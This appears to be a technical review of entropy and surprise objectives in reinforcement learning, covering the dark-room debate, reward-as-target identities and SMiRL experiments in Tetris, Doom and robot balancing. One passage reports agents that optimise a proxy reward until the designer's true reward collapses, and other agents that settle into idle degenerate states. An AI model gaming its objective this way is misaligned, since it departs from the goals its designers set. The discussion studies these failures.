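# Does controlling surprise earn task reward? Evidence on entropy objectives as a learning signal

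## State entropy, surprise and task reward: what is being compared

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which behaviour earns it the most reward. A person usually supplies the reward, such as points in a video game or the distance a robot has covered. Since the early 1990s, some researchers have instead built agents that compute a reward from their own experience, most often from how predictable it was, and never see the designer's score. Some of these agents earn reward for reaching familiar situations, others for reaching unfamiliar ones. A designer would like to know whether either kind ends up doing the task anyway.

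Whether controlling surprise earns task reward is mostly an empirical question. But "entropy", "surprise" and "correlates with task reward" each have more than one meaning in this literature, so readers can easily take a result in the wrong sense.

### A marble on a tray

In a simple example game, a marble sits in one of four slots in a row on a tray, numbered 1 to 4. Each turn, the player pushes the marble one slot left or right, or holds it still. Then someone knocks the table. The knock shifts the marble one slot left one time in ten and one slot right one time in ten, and otherwise the marble stays put. Walls at both ends keep the marble on the tray. The designer gives a point for every turn that ends with the marble in slot 2, and the game stops after 100 turns.

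The slot that holds the marble is the state. Pushing left, pushing right and holding are the actions. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state; "always push back towards slot 2" is one, and choosing among the three actions at random is another. One run of 100 turns is an episode, and the sum of the rewards over it is the return. (Many papers count later rewards for less, by a discount factor, which makes no difference to anything below.)

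*An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2022) calls a reward extrinsic when an expert provides it for a particular task. The designer's points are extrinsic rewards, and their sum over the episode is the task reward. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) defines an intrinsic reward as one that depends only on what the agent observes during its lifetime and on no hidden property of the environment. A self-organising objective is a training objective built from intrinsic reward alone.

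### Entropy, surprise and the bound between them

A policy's state distribution, d, records how often the policy leaves the agent in each state. A player who always pushes back to slot 2 finds the marble there after 80% of knocks, in slot 1 after 10%, in slot 3 after 10%, and in the long run never in slot 4. State entropy measures how spread out these frequencies are:

H(d) = −Σ d(s) log d(s)

With natural logarithms, the unit of entropy is the nat (one bit is 0.69 nats). The frequencies just given have an entropy of 0.64 nats. With four slots, entropy can range from zero, for a marble that never moves, to log 4, or 1.39 nats, for one that spends equal time in each slot.

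The surprise of a single observation is −log p(s), where p(s) is the probability that a density model, fitted to the states already seen, gave to the state s that then occurred. If the model gives slot 2 a probability of 0.8 and slot 1 a probability of 0.1, the surprise is 0.22 nats when the marble is found in slot 2 and 2.30 nats when it is found in slot 1. Surprise minimisation rewards the agent for likely states, and surprise maximisation rewards it for unlikely ones.

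The two quantities meet in the average. For any model p,

average surprise = −Σ d(s) log p(s) = H(d) + Σ d(s) log [d(s) / p(s)]

The last sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model is from the true frequencies. It is never negative, because log x is at most x − 1, so the same sum with the fraction inverted is at most Σ p(s) − Σ d(s), which is at most zero. Average surprise is therefore an upper bound on state entropy, and the two are equal only when p and d agree on every state. A player who holds to slot 2 while the model still gives every slot a probability of 0.25 has a state entropy of 0.64 nats and an average surprise of 1.39 nats. The difference of 0.75 nats is the model's error.

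*SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019) uses this inequality to justify its surprise-minimising agent. The agent's reward is log p(s), the negative of surprise, under a model that is refitted after every step. Lowering average surprise also lowers the upper bound on the agent's state entropy, but the inequality does not guarantee that raising average surprise raises state entropy. For example, if the marble stays in slot 4 and the model keeps giving that slot a probability of 0.01, average surprise is 4.61 nats but state entropy is zero.

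Exact equality is also rarer than the formula implies, since the model may be too simple to match the true distribution. For Tetris, Berseth and colleagues used a model that treats each square of the board as independent of the others. If two squares are always both full or both empty, half the time each, their true joint entropy is 0.69 nats, but their average surprise under this model stays at 1.39 nats however much data it is fitted to. An agent trained on that reward earns nothing extra from the link between the squares.

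When states are continuous, like the joint angles of a robot, integrals replace the sums and entropy can be negative. Belikov notes that the entropy of a distribution that narrows to a point falls to minus infinity. This is why Berseth and colleagues could estimate an entropy of −5.9 for a random agent in TakeCover, a game of dodging fireballs, and −13.2 for their trained one. Only the difference between such figures means much. The entropy gap is how far trained agents can push state entropy below or above that of a random agent. An environment is unstable if its state entropy grows unless the agent acts to hold it down. The knocked tray is unstable, but if nobody knocks the tray, a player can have zero entropy by doing nothing.

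### Three entropies that need not move together

State entropy is easy to confuse with two other quantities. Next-state entropy, H(S′|S,A), is the uncertainty that remains about the next state once the present state and the action are known. Action entropy, H(A|S), is the randomness in the agent's own choice. Leave the table unknocked for a moment and compare two players:

- One shuttles the marble between slots 1 and 2 for ever: state entropy 0.69, next-state entropy 0, action entropy 0.
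- One keeps it in slot 4, tossing a coin between holding it and pushing it against the wall: state entropy 0, next-state entropy 0, action entropy 0.69.

Next-state entropy is zero in both lines because, as Belikov points out, it is zero in any deterministic environment whatever the agent does. With the knocks restored, all three quantities vary. These are long-run averages that follow from the rules of the game:

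| Policy | State entropy (nats) | Next-state entropy (nats) | Action entropy (nats) | Points per 100 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 1.39 | 0.48 | 1.10 | 25 |
| Back to slot 2, but a random action on half the turns | 1.16 | 0.57 | 0.87 | 53 |
| Always back to slot 2 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0 | 80 |
| Always back to slot 4 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |

A player who stops acting at random and tries to keep the marble in slot 2 more than halves the state entropy. But this also raises the next-state entropy, because a knock in the middle of the tray has three possible outcomes and a knock beside a wall has two. Knowing the current state cannot, on average, make the next state harder to guess, so long-run state entropy never falls below next-state entropy. An agent that keeps its state entropy low therefore also limits its next-state entropy, but one that keeps only its next-state entropy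 low may still let the marble wander over the whole tray.

Reinforcement learning has used action entropy most, as a bonus that keeps an agent from settling on one behaviour too early. The entropy of state-action pairs is state entropy plus average action entropy, so an agent can raise the total through either part, and it behaves quite differently depending on which one it raises. Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a manipulation task and then put an obstacle across the best route. An action entropy bonus typically produces small variations around a single route, so one large obstacle can block them all. The agents trained with a state entropy bonus had spread over several routes and often got past the obstacle.

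Papers also differ in what they mean by "surprise". Berseth and colleagues score the probability of the state itself. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, score the probability of what comes next given the current observation and the action. On the unknocked tray, the player who shuttles between slots 1 and 2 would soon earn nothing from Burda and colleagues' reward, despite a state entropy of 0.69. Berseth and colleagues also measure surprise against the current episode, whereas novelty-seeking methods measure it against everything the agent has met so far. Maximising surprise in one paper is therefore seldom the exact opposite of minimising it in another.

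### Keeping order, and seeking novelty

The idea that an agent might live by keeping order comes from physics and biology. In *What Is Life?*, Schrödinger (1944) argued that organisms put off the decay into disorder that overtakes other matter by drawing order from their surroundings, chiefly as food, which keeps them at a "fairly low entropy level". He meant thermodynamic entropy, a physical property of matter, rather than a measure of how often states occur. The neuroscientist Karl Friston later put the idea in statistical terms in his free energy principle. He argued that a living thing must keep returning to a small set of sensory states, so its average surprise must stay low over the long run. Because it cannot compute that surprise directly, it lowers an upper bound on it, called free energy. Berseth and colleagues cite both men, and they built their agent to find out what behaviour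 the motive of keeping order produces in software.

The opposite tradition is called curiosity. An earlier design of Schmidhuber's rewarded an agent whenever its model of the world predicted wrongly. In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991), he saw that such an agent fixes on whatever is inherently unpredictable in a partly random world, so he rewarded improvement in the predictions instead. In a test world of 100 states whose reactions were partly random, the model's error fell up to ten times faster under this reward than under random exploration. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) describes the change as a move from what surprises the agent to what it "is coming to understand". A related measure, information gain, is how much an observation reduces uncertainty about how the environment works.

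Each objective has a degenerate solution. A surprise minimiser can satisfy its objective by staying where nothing happens (the dark room problem), though defenders of Friston's principle deny that this problem applies to living things. A surprise maximiser can do so by watching noise that it can never learn to predict (the noisy-TV problem). *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) attributes this failure to confusing uncertainty that more data would remove with randomness that it would not, and adds that the agent may hold the remote control and be able to turn on the TV. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, had already compared an agent that always stays in the dark with one in front of a screen of white noise, and judged both situations boring because neither leaves the agent anything to learn.

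### Three claims about task reward

State entropy depends on how often the agent is in each state, not on which states they are. On the unknocked tray, a marble resting in slot 2 and a marble resting in slot 4 both have zero entropy, but one earns 100 points and the other earns none. Low entropy therefore doesn't by itself imply a high or low score. Any link between them depends on which states the environment lets an agent hold, how much effort that takes, and which states the designer chose to reward. When people say that surprise "correlates with" task reward, they can mean any of three separate claims.

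One comparison is across policies, and involves running several agents, measuring the intrinsic reward and task return of each, and computing the correlation between the two. For the first three policies in the table, the correlation between state entropy and points is −0.97, which looks like strong evidence for surprise minimisation.

A separate question is how much task reward the policy that optimises the intrinsic reward earns. On the knocked tray, the lowest possible state entropy is 0.33 nats, which a player reaches by holding the marble against a wall. Holding it at slot 4 earns nothing, while holding it at slot 1 earns 10 points per 100 turns because stray knocks move it into slot 2. Random play earns 25. Adding the slot 4 policy to the other three changes the correlation from −0.97 to +0.17. The first figure was correct for the three policies sampled, but they did not include the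 one that optimisation would have found.

Researchers have found the same gap in less artificial settings. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, studied proxy rewards, which stand in for a designer's true objective, such as average vehicle speed in place of commuting time in a traffic simulator. In four realistic environments and a small grid world, the proxy correlated with the true reward as long as the agent followed an ordinary base policy. Once they optimised the proxy, the correlation broke down and the true reward fell below what the base policy had earned. They measured correlation over the states and actions that a single policy visits rather than across policies, but both statistics share a weakness. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) shows that a known correlation places no constraint on states and actions that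 the reference policy never visits, so optimisation can lead the agent to them. Belikov gives an example from intrinsic motivation, a reward meant to combine varied states with predictable outcomes. In practice the variety term is the same for every state in a batch of training data, so the agent can improve only on predictability and may settle into a few easily predicted states.

A good score for a policy that optimises surprise also doesn't establish that, among agents trained in other ways, the more surprised ones score higher. Burda and colleagues trained agents on curiosity alone across 48 Atari games and used the game score only to evaluate them. The agents beat random play in 75% of the games with one way of encoding the screen and in 70% with another. In a few games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey, they could do worse than random. These results are direct evidence only about agents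 trained to optimise surprise.

The remaining claim is about how fast the agent learns when it receives both rewards. Aubret and colleagues give the usual form as a weighted sum, r = α r_int + β r_ext. Suppose the player on the knocked tray receives the designer's point minus α times the surprise. Once the density model is accurate, holding to slot 2 remains the best policy for any α below about 2.2, even though a player minimising surprise alone would send the marble to the wall. A surprise term can therefore be harmless or useful when added to the task reward, even where it fails as the sole objective. Whether it is useful depends on how many episodes the agent needs to learn, which can't be determined from a correlation across finished policies or from the final score of a surprise minimiser.

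Berseth and colleagues test surprise alone and surprise combined with a task reward in separate experiments. They expected the combined reward to speed up learning where the task already favours avoiding unpredictable events such as falls. Part of the benefit may come from more frequent feedback. Their task reward in Tetris is −1 when the agent loses and 0 otherwise, whereas surprise gives the agent a signal to learn from on every move.

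## The dark room objection and the role of a target distribution

Friston argued that living things act to keep their average surprise low. Critics have objected for more than a decade that, if so, a dark, silent room should suit them perfectly, because almost nothing changes there and after a while they could predict nearly everything they sense. Yet animals play, explore and forage, and people find long stretches of darkness and silence hard to bear. The debate has mostly been about brains, but the answer depends on where an agent's probabilities come from, which anyone building a surprise-minimising program also has to decide.

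### A creature that expects light and food

*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) presents a disagreement as a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Thornton) and a philosopher (Clark). Thornton put the objection as a dilemma. If the agent's probabilities are simply the frequencies of the raw sensory data, its best policy is to go to the nearest dark room and never move again. If the agent may instead interpret its senses in whatever way the theorist likes, the dark room is no longer a problem, but any behaviour can count as reducing surprise, and the theory is true by definition.

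Friston answered by separating the entropy of the sensations, H(s), from their average surprise given the agent's model m, which he writes H(s|m). A dark room has a low H(s). But evolution and development have given most animals a model in which light, food and company are likely, so sitting in the dark has a high average surprise under that model. The same gap appeared when the marble rested in slot 4 under a model that gave that slot a low probability. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013) calls the dark room problem a misapprehension for this reason, and suggests that natural selection could have supplied expectations such as an aversion to low blood sugar or dehydration. Cave animals, whose models are suited to the dark, do stay in it.

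The arithmetic is correct, and it defeats the objection in its simplest form. The drawback is that nobody can work out where an animal will go until they have described its model. Friston accepted this openly. In the dialogue he says "Dark-Room agents can only exist if they can exist", and he calls the tautology deliberate, comparing it to the one in "the fittest survive".

Thornton imagined four camera robots at a football match that all minimise surprise but behave differently when a pink blob appears in the corner of the picture. They differ only in how they assign probabilities. The first models light and solid objects, treats pink as mildly unlikely, and crashes into a barrier while trying to sharpen the edge of the blob. The second expects pictures to consist of blobs and does nothing. The third expects fine texture everywhere, so it wanders off and ends up in a back room facing a tartan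 flag. The fourth has a model of football, recognises the blob as a pink elephant on the pitch, and flees.

Clark and Friston replied that selection would narrow the choice, since only robots with suitable probabilities would survive or satisfy their designer. Clark then objected that selection needs a niche and a span of time to average over, and he couldn't see what in the theory fixed either. Friston held that the theory specifies one best agent for each environment, while Clark doubted that it could identify which of the many animals in a wood was optimal. Evolution may set the probabilities for animals, but a robot's designer chooses them, and in doing so largely chooses the robot's behaviour.

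### The objection revived, and two replies

*The Dark Room Problem* (Sun and Firestone, 2020) revives the objection against predictive processing, a family of theories on which the mind's core aim is to minimise errors in its own predictions. The paper quotes the philosopher Colin Klein in answer to the obvious reply that a person in the room would get hungry. Klein points out that hunger in a dark room is easy to predict: it gets worse, and then you die. A theory based on prediction error therefore has to explain why that error would make the person leave the room.

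The surprise-minimization account also has to explain why people act on a failed prediction instead of dropping it. A thirsty person who predicts drinking a glass of water can remove the mismatch by drinking or by no longer predicting it, and changing the prediction may be easier than finding water. A theorist could say that this prediction can't be revised, but people on a religious fast or a hunger strike apparently do revise it.

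That leaves Friston's own answer, that people predict they will not linger in dark rooms. Sun and Firestone grant that this explains why people leave the room, but worry that it would explain any other behaviour equally well. They compare it to the behaviourist B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing. Noam Chomsky replied that this claim was either false or empty, and Sun and Firestone think the same is true of Friston's answer. Either we don't make such predictions about ourselves, or "we predicted it" will fit every possible action.

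Two letters in the same journal answered them. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism* (2020), argue that the predictions behind action have to be optimistic. A body goes on expecting adequate glucose throughout a famine, and the animal forages because this expectation doesn't adjust. Whether an animal acts to fulfil a prediction or revises it depends on the prediction's precision, meaning the confidence the brain attaches to it. In a hunger striker, ideological expectations temporarily have more precision than bodily ones. They add that once a theorist specifies an organism's body and niche, and with them its initial expectations, everything else must follow from minimising long-term prediction error.

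That last claim is substantive and could turn out to be wrong, but it makes the initial expectations an input to the theory. In their rejoinder, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020), Sun and Firestone say that a forecast is optimistic only relative to what somebody wants. A hopeful ascetic expects a day of solitary meditation, while a hopeful host expects a feast. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* (2024), which is sympathetic to Friston's approach, also rejects the label "optimistic", because an agent built to seek out dark rooms would be just as "optimistic" about finding itself in one.

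The rejoinder's best argument concerns predictions that people hope to falsify. Someone going out for the evening expects to drink too much and asks friends to keep watch. If predictions bring themselves about, the forecast should lead to more drinking. The example shows the difference between forecasting what will happen and specifying what ought to happen. An agent that uses one distribution for both must get its forecasts wrong wherever it wants the world to change. This fairly describes what Van de Cruys and colleagues call optimism, but it fits the drinker poorly, because the drinker's forecast is accurate and unwelcome.

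Seth, Millidge and colleagues, in *Curious Inferences* (2020), argue instead that agents minimise prediction error over the long run. Leaving the room raises prediction error now but teaches the agent things that will lower it later, so the objective includes a term for information gain. They concede that their account will "perhaps not" explain rollercoasters and poetry in detail, and they describe the free energy principle as a framework for producing testable hypotheses rather than a testable hypothesis itself. Sun and Firestone object that the letter doesn't specify whether the long run is a day, a lifetime, or the history of the species. This matters less for an artificial agent, since its programmer has to enter the horizon as a number. But on this account the agent leaves the dark room because of the information gain term, which a plain surprise minimiser doesn't have.

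### Surprise under a fixed target is reward with its sign changed

Klein (2020), in *Predictive Processing*, an unpublished letter on the same dispute, complains that the theory's toolkit contains "no desires, no drives, no reward signals". If the model is a fixed target, though, it already contains a reward. Suppose a designer gives each state a reward r(s) and turns the rewards into probabilities:

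p*(s) = exp(r(s)) / Z, with Z = Σ exp(r(s))

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities sum to one. The surprise of a state under this model is −log p*(s) = log Z − r(s). Averaging over the agent's state distribution d gives

expected surprise = log Z − Σ d(s) r(s) = log Z − expected reward

Since log Z is the same for every policy, the policy that minimizes expected surprise also maximizes expected reward. The derivation requires no assumptions about the environment. Conversely, any fixed distribution p* that gives every state some probability defines a reward, log p*(s).

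On the knocked tray, where the designer gives one point for slot 2, average surprise under this target is 0.94 nats for a player who always pushes back to slot 2 and 1.74 nats for one who always pushes back to slot 4. Ranking the two players by state entropy reverses their order.

In the agent of Berseth and colleagues, the model learns from the agent's own history. Once a sufficiently flexible model of this kind matches the agent's state distribution d, expected surprise equals the state entropy H(d), so every policy that stays in a single state is optimal, whatever the reward there.

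A small example with three states and the target p* = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) shows the difference. The formula gives this target for rewards of 1.95, 0.69 and 0 (the logarithms of 7, 2 and 1, so Z = 10). The agent can divide its time among the states in any proportion.

| Share of time in states 1, 2 and 3 | Average reward | Surprise, fixed target (nats) | Surprise, self-fitted model (nats) | KL divergence from the target (nats) |
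|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always state 1 | 1.95 | 0.357 | 0 | 0.357 |
| Always state 3 | 0 | 2.303 | 0 | 2.303 |
| One third each | 0.88 | 1.423 | 1.099 | 0.324 |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.50 | 0.802 | 0.802 | 0 |

Surprise under the fixed target ranks the four policies exactly by reward. Surprise under the self-fitted model doesn't distinguish the best policy from the worst, and it ranks both ahead of the two policies with intermediate rewards.

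While the model is still learning, the agent's early visits can break the tie between the policies by chance. Suppose the model starts by counting one imaginary visit to each state, and the agent happens to spend its first ten turns in state 3. The model then gives state 3 a probability of 11/13, so another turn there has a surprise of 0.17 nats, while a first visit to state 1 has a surprise of 2.56 nats. The agent now has an incentive to stay in state 3, the worst state, and each further turn there strengthens it.

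The last column of the table belongs to a third objective, in which the agent minimises the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from its state distribution to the fixed target:

KL(d‖p*) = log Z − expected reward − H(d)

An agent that minimises this divergence maximises reward plus entropy. The entropy bonus keeps it from settling in one state but reduces the reward it earns. Spending a third of the time in each state gives a divergence of 0.324, slightly better than the 0.357 for always being in state 1, although it earns less than half the reward. The policy that minimises the divergence matches the target exactly and earns 1.50 out of a possible 1.95. A designer can shrink this loss by multiplying the rewards before building the target. Multiplying them by five gives a target with 99.8% of its probability on state 1, and matching it earns 1.94 on the original scale. Fitting the target to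 the agent's own history would be useless here, because the divergence would be zero whatever the agent did.

If the target distribution is fixed and built from the reward, low surprise means high reward by construction. An experiment with such an agent could show whether the learning algorithm works, but not that controlling surprise is a way to earn reward. Only when the agent fits the target itself is there an empirical claim to test, namely that in some environments the states an agent can most easily stay in are the ones a designer would reward.

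*Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* (2018), which belongs to Friston's own tradition, makes a similar distinction. It finds that without preferences, minimum free energy reflects how well the agent's beliefs fit its world, while with preferences it also reflects how well the agent gets what it prefers. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) applies the point to software. Friston answers the dark room objection by appealing to expectations that come with an animal's body, but an agent rewarded only for matching its own history has no such expectations. Furutanpey and Dustdar note that in a static maze, standing still anywhere is optimal for such an agent, and in experiments some agents have gone idle.

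### The same identity in other words

John Wentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, states the identity in terms of codes. An efficient code gives short strings to likely states and long ones to unlikely states, so the length of a state's string is its surprise in bits. Under a code designed for a world that probably contains a house, a pile of lumber needs a long string, and building the lumber into a house shortens the string. Wentworth shows that every utility function has a matching code, so maximising expected utility is the same problem as minimising expected string length.

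He then splits the expected length into the entropy of the world and its divergence from the target, and interprets utility maximisation as making the world more predictable and more like a particular model. Only the sum has to fall, so the divergence can rise if the entropy falls by more. In the table, moving from the policy that copies the target to the one that stays in state 1 lowers the entropy by 0.802 and raises the divergence by 0.357.

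Commenters on the post identified two limits of this account. For a utility that grows without bound, such as the number of paperclips in the world, Z can be infinite, so no proper target distribution exists. Wentworth replied that one can leave the distribution unnormalised and compare only the differences between states. The commenter localdeity described someone who dislikes a random quarter of the possible states of a 100-bit world and likes the rest equally. Fully satisfying this person reduces the world's entropy only from 100 bits to 99.58. Utility can therefore be at its maximum while entropy is almost at its maximum too, even though the identity holds exactly.

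Hafner, Ortega and colleagues, including Friston, build a general account of agents on the KL version in *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (2020), a conceptual paper with no experiments. They derive reward plus an entropy bonus from the target exp(r)/Z, and recover ordinary expected reward in the limit where the target becomes so sharp that the bonus no longer matters. They also say that surprise minimisation "can lead to trivial solutions", which matching a broad target discourages.

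Hafner and colleagues use the entropy of whole sequences of inputs, whereas the table uses the entropy of shares of time. The two differ for the player who moves the marble back and forth between two slots forever, because that player divides the time between slots but produces a perfectly predictable sequence. Hafner and colleagues point out that the sequence entropy is constant when the environment is deterministic and the agent's actions have no randomness. Matching the target then becomes surprise minimisation again, and they look to information gain to prevent a collapse.

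They would also like the target to be an expressive learned model of the world, and suggest that this might make task rewards optional. An agent with such a target would seek inputs in proportion to how well its class of models could learn to predict them. The identity still holds, but the reward it guarantees is now predictability under that class of models. Whether doing a designer's task earns much of that reward is again an empirical question.

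### Bodily needs as the target

Animals seem to have targets that no designer specified, such as a body temperature or blood glucose level. In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, Keramati and Gutkin (2014) define reward using such targets. They represent the animal's internal state H as a point in a space with one dimension for each regulated variable. The ideal state is the setpoint, and the distance from it is the drive, D(H). An outcome is rewarding to the extent that it reduces the drive. They note that one can also interpret the drive as surprise, D(H) = −ln p(H), which makes the setpoint the peak of a fixed target distribution.

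Defining drive as distance from a setpoint addresses Klein's example of a hungry person in the dark. The person's falling glucose is easy to predict, but it still moves away from the setpoint, so the drive grows and food becomes more rewarding.

Keramati and Gutkin also prove that seeking these rewards and keeping the body stable lead to the same policy, provided the animal discounts the future, counting a reward t steps away as worth γᵗ of its full value with γ below 1. In discrete steps the algebra is short:

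Σ γᵗ (Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁) = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The left side is the total discounted reward, and the bracket on the right is the total discounted deviation from the setpoint, so raising one means lowering the other. Without discounting (γ = 1), the bracketed term disappears and only the first and last states matter. Suppose an animal starts with a drive of 2 and can either go straight to the setpoint or let the drive climb to 10 first and recover on the next step. Without discounting, both routes earn 2, even if the detour nearly kills it. With γ = 0.9, the direct route still earns 2 and the detour earns 1. Discounting is needed because the reward is for improvement from one step to the next. An agent rewarded for its level of surprise at each step, like that of Berseth and colleagues, would receive less reward for the detour with or without discounting.

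The theory was compared with behaviour from an older experiment in which animals received a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, always after the same cue. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the animals received the cue without the ethanol and their temperature rose above normal, so they had evidently learned to warm themselves in advance. A simulated agent with a temperature setpoint, which could either start a warming response when it saw the cue or do nothing, learned the same habit. Reproducing a known pattern is modest evidence for the theory, but the simulation shows that a fixed target can lead an agent to prepare for a disturbance as well as correct for it.

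The setpoint is itself an assumption of the model, and a target made only of bodily variables would keep an agent in a dark room that met its bodily needs. In their rejoinder, Sun and Firestone imagine such a place, a "Homeostatic Room" with an intravenous drip, a thermostat and whatever else the body needs. They doubt that anyone would stay. Keramati and Gutkin's agent would stay, because its drive there is zero and no action could lower it. To get the agent out, someone would have to add friends, walks or music to the target, and each addition amounts to another reward.

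### Scarcity as a substitute for a target

Belikov proposes keeping the objective and changing the agent's environment. His research agenda of September 2026 adds an energy level between 0 and 1 to the agent's state. Every action uses some energy, and only certain places, such as charging pads, restore it. Below a critical level, the motors become noisy or some actions stop working. He expects this to make idle or repetitive habits unsustainable, so that agents forage, act, and return to base. He also expects other agents to help by disturbing comfortable niches and competing for them, unless they turn out to be predictable or divide up the territory. The agenda outlines experiments but reports no results.

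His detailed argument is about agents that maximise empowerment, a measure of how much their actions determine what happens next. Such an agent may play forever with a switch that has many settings. Weak, noisy motors would reduce its control and therefore its reward.

The argument applies only partly to surprise minimisation. To an agent that sits in a motionless room and fits its model to its own history, a draining battery is just another predictable quantity, much like the hunger in Klein's example. The charge falls to zero and stays there, and soon nothing surprises the agent. On the knocked tray, however, a player too weak to push would see the marble wander over all four slots and state entropy climb back to its maximum, so occasional trips to a charger could be worth the disruption. Scarcity can therefore give a surprise minimiser a reason to act only where running out of energy exposes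 it to disorder. Even then, the designer benefits only if the states the agent maintains after recharging earn points.

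## Surprise-minimising agents in Tetris, Doom and balancing tasks

Berseth and colleagues tested whether an agent that fits its density model to its own history would end up doing the task a designer had in mind. They tried their method, SMiRL (Surprise Minimizing RL), on Tetris, the shooting game Doom and a simulated humanoid robot. They released the work in December 2019 and presented it at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2021.

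Later papers often rely on these experiments to link surprise with task reward. Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024) cite them in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* for the claim that entropy control "can correlate with task rewards in some environments", and on that basis use game scores to judge their own agents.

In every SMiRL environment, something keeps disturbing the agent, such as falling blocks, fireballs or shoves. Berseth and colleagues say the method needs this. Without disturbance, the agent could settle into a single state and satisfy the objective through "mere inaction".

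### The training loop

An episode stands for one lifetime, and it runs as follows:

1. The agent begins with a history that contains only the opening state.
2. It fits the density model to the history, which gives the model's parameters, θ.
3. It chooses an action on the basis of the current state, θ, and the number of turns played so far, t.
4. The environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives as its reward the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that state.
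5. The new state joins the history, and the agent goes back to step 2 until the episode ends.
6. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy, and the program throws the history away.

Only the policy carries over from one lifetime to the next. Berseth and colleagues updated it with deep Q-learning in the games and TRPO for the robot, but any other reinforcement learning algorithm could replace them.

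In Tetris, the state is a picture of the board with one binary value per cell, 1 for full and 0 for empty. The density model stores one number per cell, θᵢ, the share of frames so far in which cell i was full. The reward adds up the cells:

r = Σ [sᵢ log θᵢ + (1 − sᵢ) log(1 − θᵢ)]

Take a cell that was empty in nine of the last ten frames, counting from the start of the episode, so that θᵢ = 0.1. If it is empty again, it contributes ln 0.9, or −0.11. If a block now fills it, it contributes ln 0.1, or −2.30. A piece that lands on three such cells therefore costs the agent about 6.6 nats more than leaving them empty would have. (Taken literally, the formula gives an infinite penalty when a block first lands on a cell that has always been empty, so a working program has to keep θᵢ slightly away from 0 and 1.)

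The reward for a given board depends on the boards that came before it. A board with a full left-hand column gets a high reward if that column has been full for most of the episode and a low reward if it has been empty. If the agent saw only the board, the same move in the same position could get different rewards at different times, which standard reinforcement learning algorithms assume doesn't happen. Berseth and colleagues therefore give the policy θ and t as well as the board.

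The agent needs to see both θ and t because each new value of θᵢ is an average of the old value and the latest frame, weighted by the number of frames so far. If a block fills the example cell in the eleventh frame, θᵢ rises from 0.10 to 0.18. If the same thing happens after 100 frames, θᵢ rises only to 0.11. When the agent sees the board, θ and t, the rule that produces the next board, the next θ and the reward stays the same throughout training. Berseth and colleagues conclude that SMiRL has the same convergence properties as ordinary reinforcement learning.

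This arrangement also lets the agent plan around its own future expectations. In *Emergent behavior by minimizing chaos*, Berseth (2020) explains that the agent can earn more reward by going to states that are already familiar, or by going to states that will change its model so that later states are familiar. Berseth attributes the more complex behaviour to the second method. The paper's example is building a house, which brings many unfamiliar sights during construction but far fewer surprises from the weather afterwards.

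For the Doom images and the robot, Berseth and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no model with a separate normal distribution for each pixel or joint reading. They also tried measuring surprise on a compressed version of the state, using a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress each state into a few numbers and reconstruct the state from them. The network needs more data than one episode provides, so it keeps training across episodes, while a simple distribution over these numbers starts afresh in each one. Because the policy's input doesn't include the network's parameters, the reward for the same situation changes during training and the convergence argument no longer applies. This version still learned faster in most of the environments where they tried it.

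### Tetris and Doom

The Tetris board was four cells wide and ten high, and each piece had three squares instead of the usual four. On each turn the agent chose a column and an orientation for the piece. An episode lasted up to 100 turns, and Berseth and colleagues counted the rows the agent cleared and the times it "died" by letting the blocks reach the top.

The experiments compared SMiRL with three other agents. One, called the oracle, trained directly on the true game reward. The other two sought novelty. ICM (intrinsic curiosity module) rewards the agent when it wrongly predicts the consequences of its actions. RND (random network distillation) rewards it when a network fails to predict a second, fixed network's output for an observation, which tends to happen when the observation is unfamiliar.

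After 2,000 epochs of training, SMiRL matched the oracle, playing almost perfectly with no deaths. The novelty seekers got worse with training because they built increasingly varied patterns of blocks instead of clearing them.

Once an agent stops dying in Tetris, survival and rows cleared effectively become one measure of success. A hundred pieces bring 300 squares onto the board. Each of the board's ten rows is four squares wide, so it can hold at most 30 squares without a complete row. An agent that survives all 100 turns must therefore have cleared between 68 and 75 rows.

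In the Doom game TakeCover, enemies appear over time and throw fireballs, and the player can only move left or right. The policy sees the last four greyscale frames, while the density model gets a single frame shrunk to 10 by 13 pixels. Berseth and colleagues measured damage as the number of times a fireball hit the player. SMiRL learned to dodge almost as well as the agent trained on the task reward, and the version with the compressed description did better still. The novelty-seeking agents again got worse. The large fall in state entropy in this game accompanied fewer hits.

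In the other Doom game, DefendTheLine, enemies advance on the player, who can shoot back with limited ammunition. Berseth and colleagues measured how long the player survived and used the game mainly to test adding a surprise term to a survival reward.

### Balancing on a cliff, a treadmill and a pedestal

The robot is a simulated humanoid that moves in a plane. Its state is the rotation of each joint and the velocity of each body part. On Cliff, it starts at the edge of a drop, in a random pose and moving forward at one metre per second. On Treadmill, the floor carries it backwards at the same speed. On Pedestal, it stands on a narrow column while random forces push it and boxes of random size hit it. Berseth and colleagues counted an episode as a fall if any part other than the feet touched the ground, or the robot ended up five metres or more below the platform.

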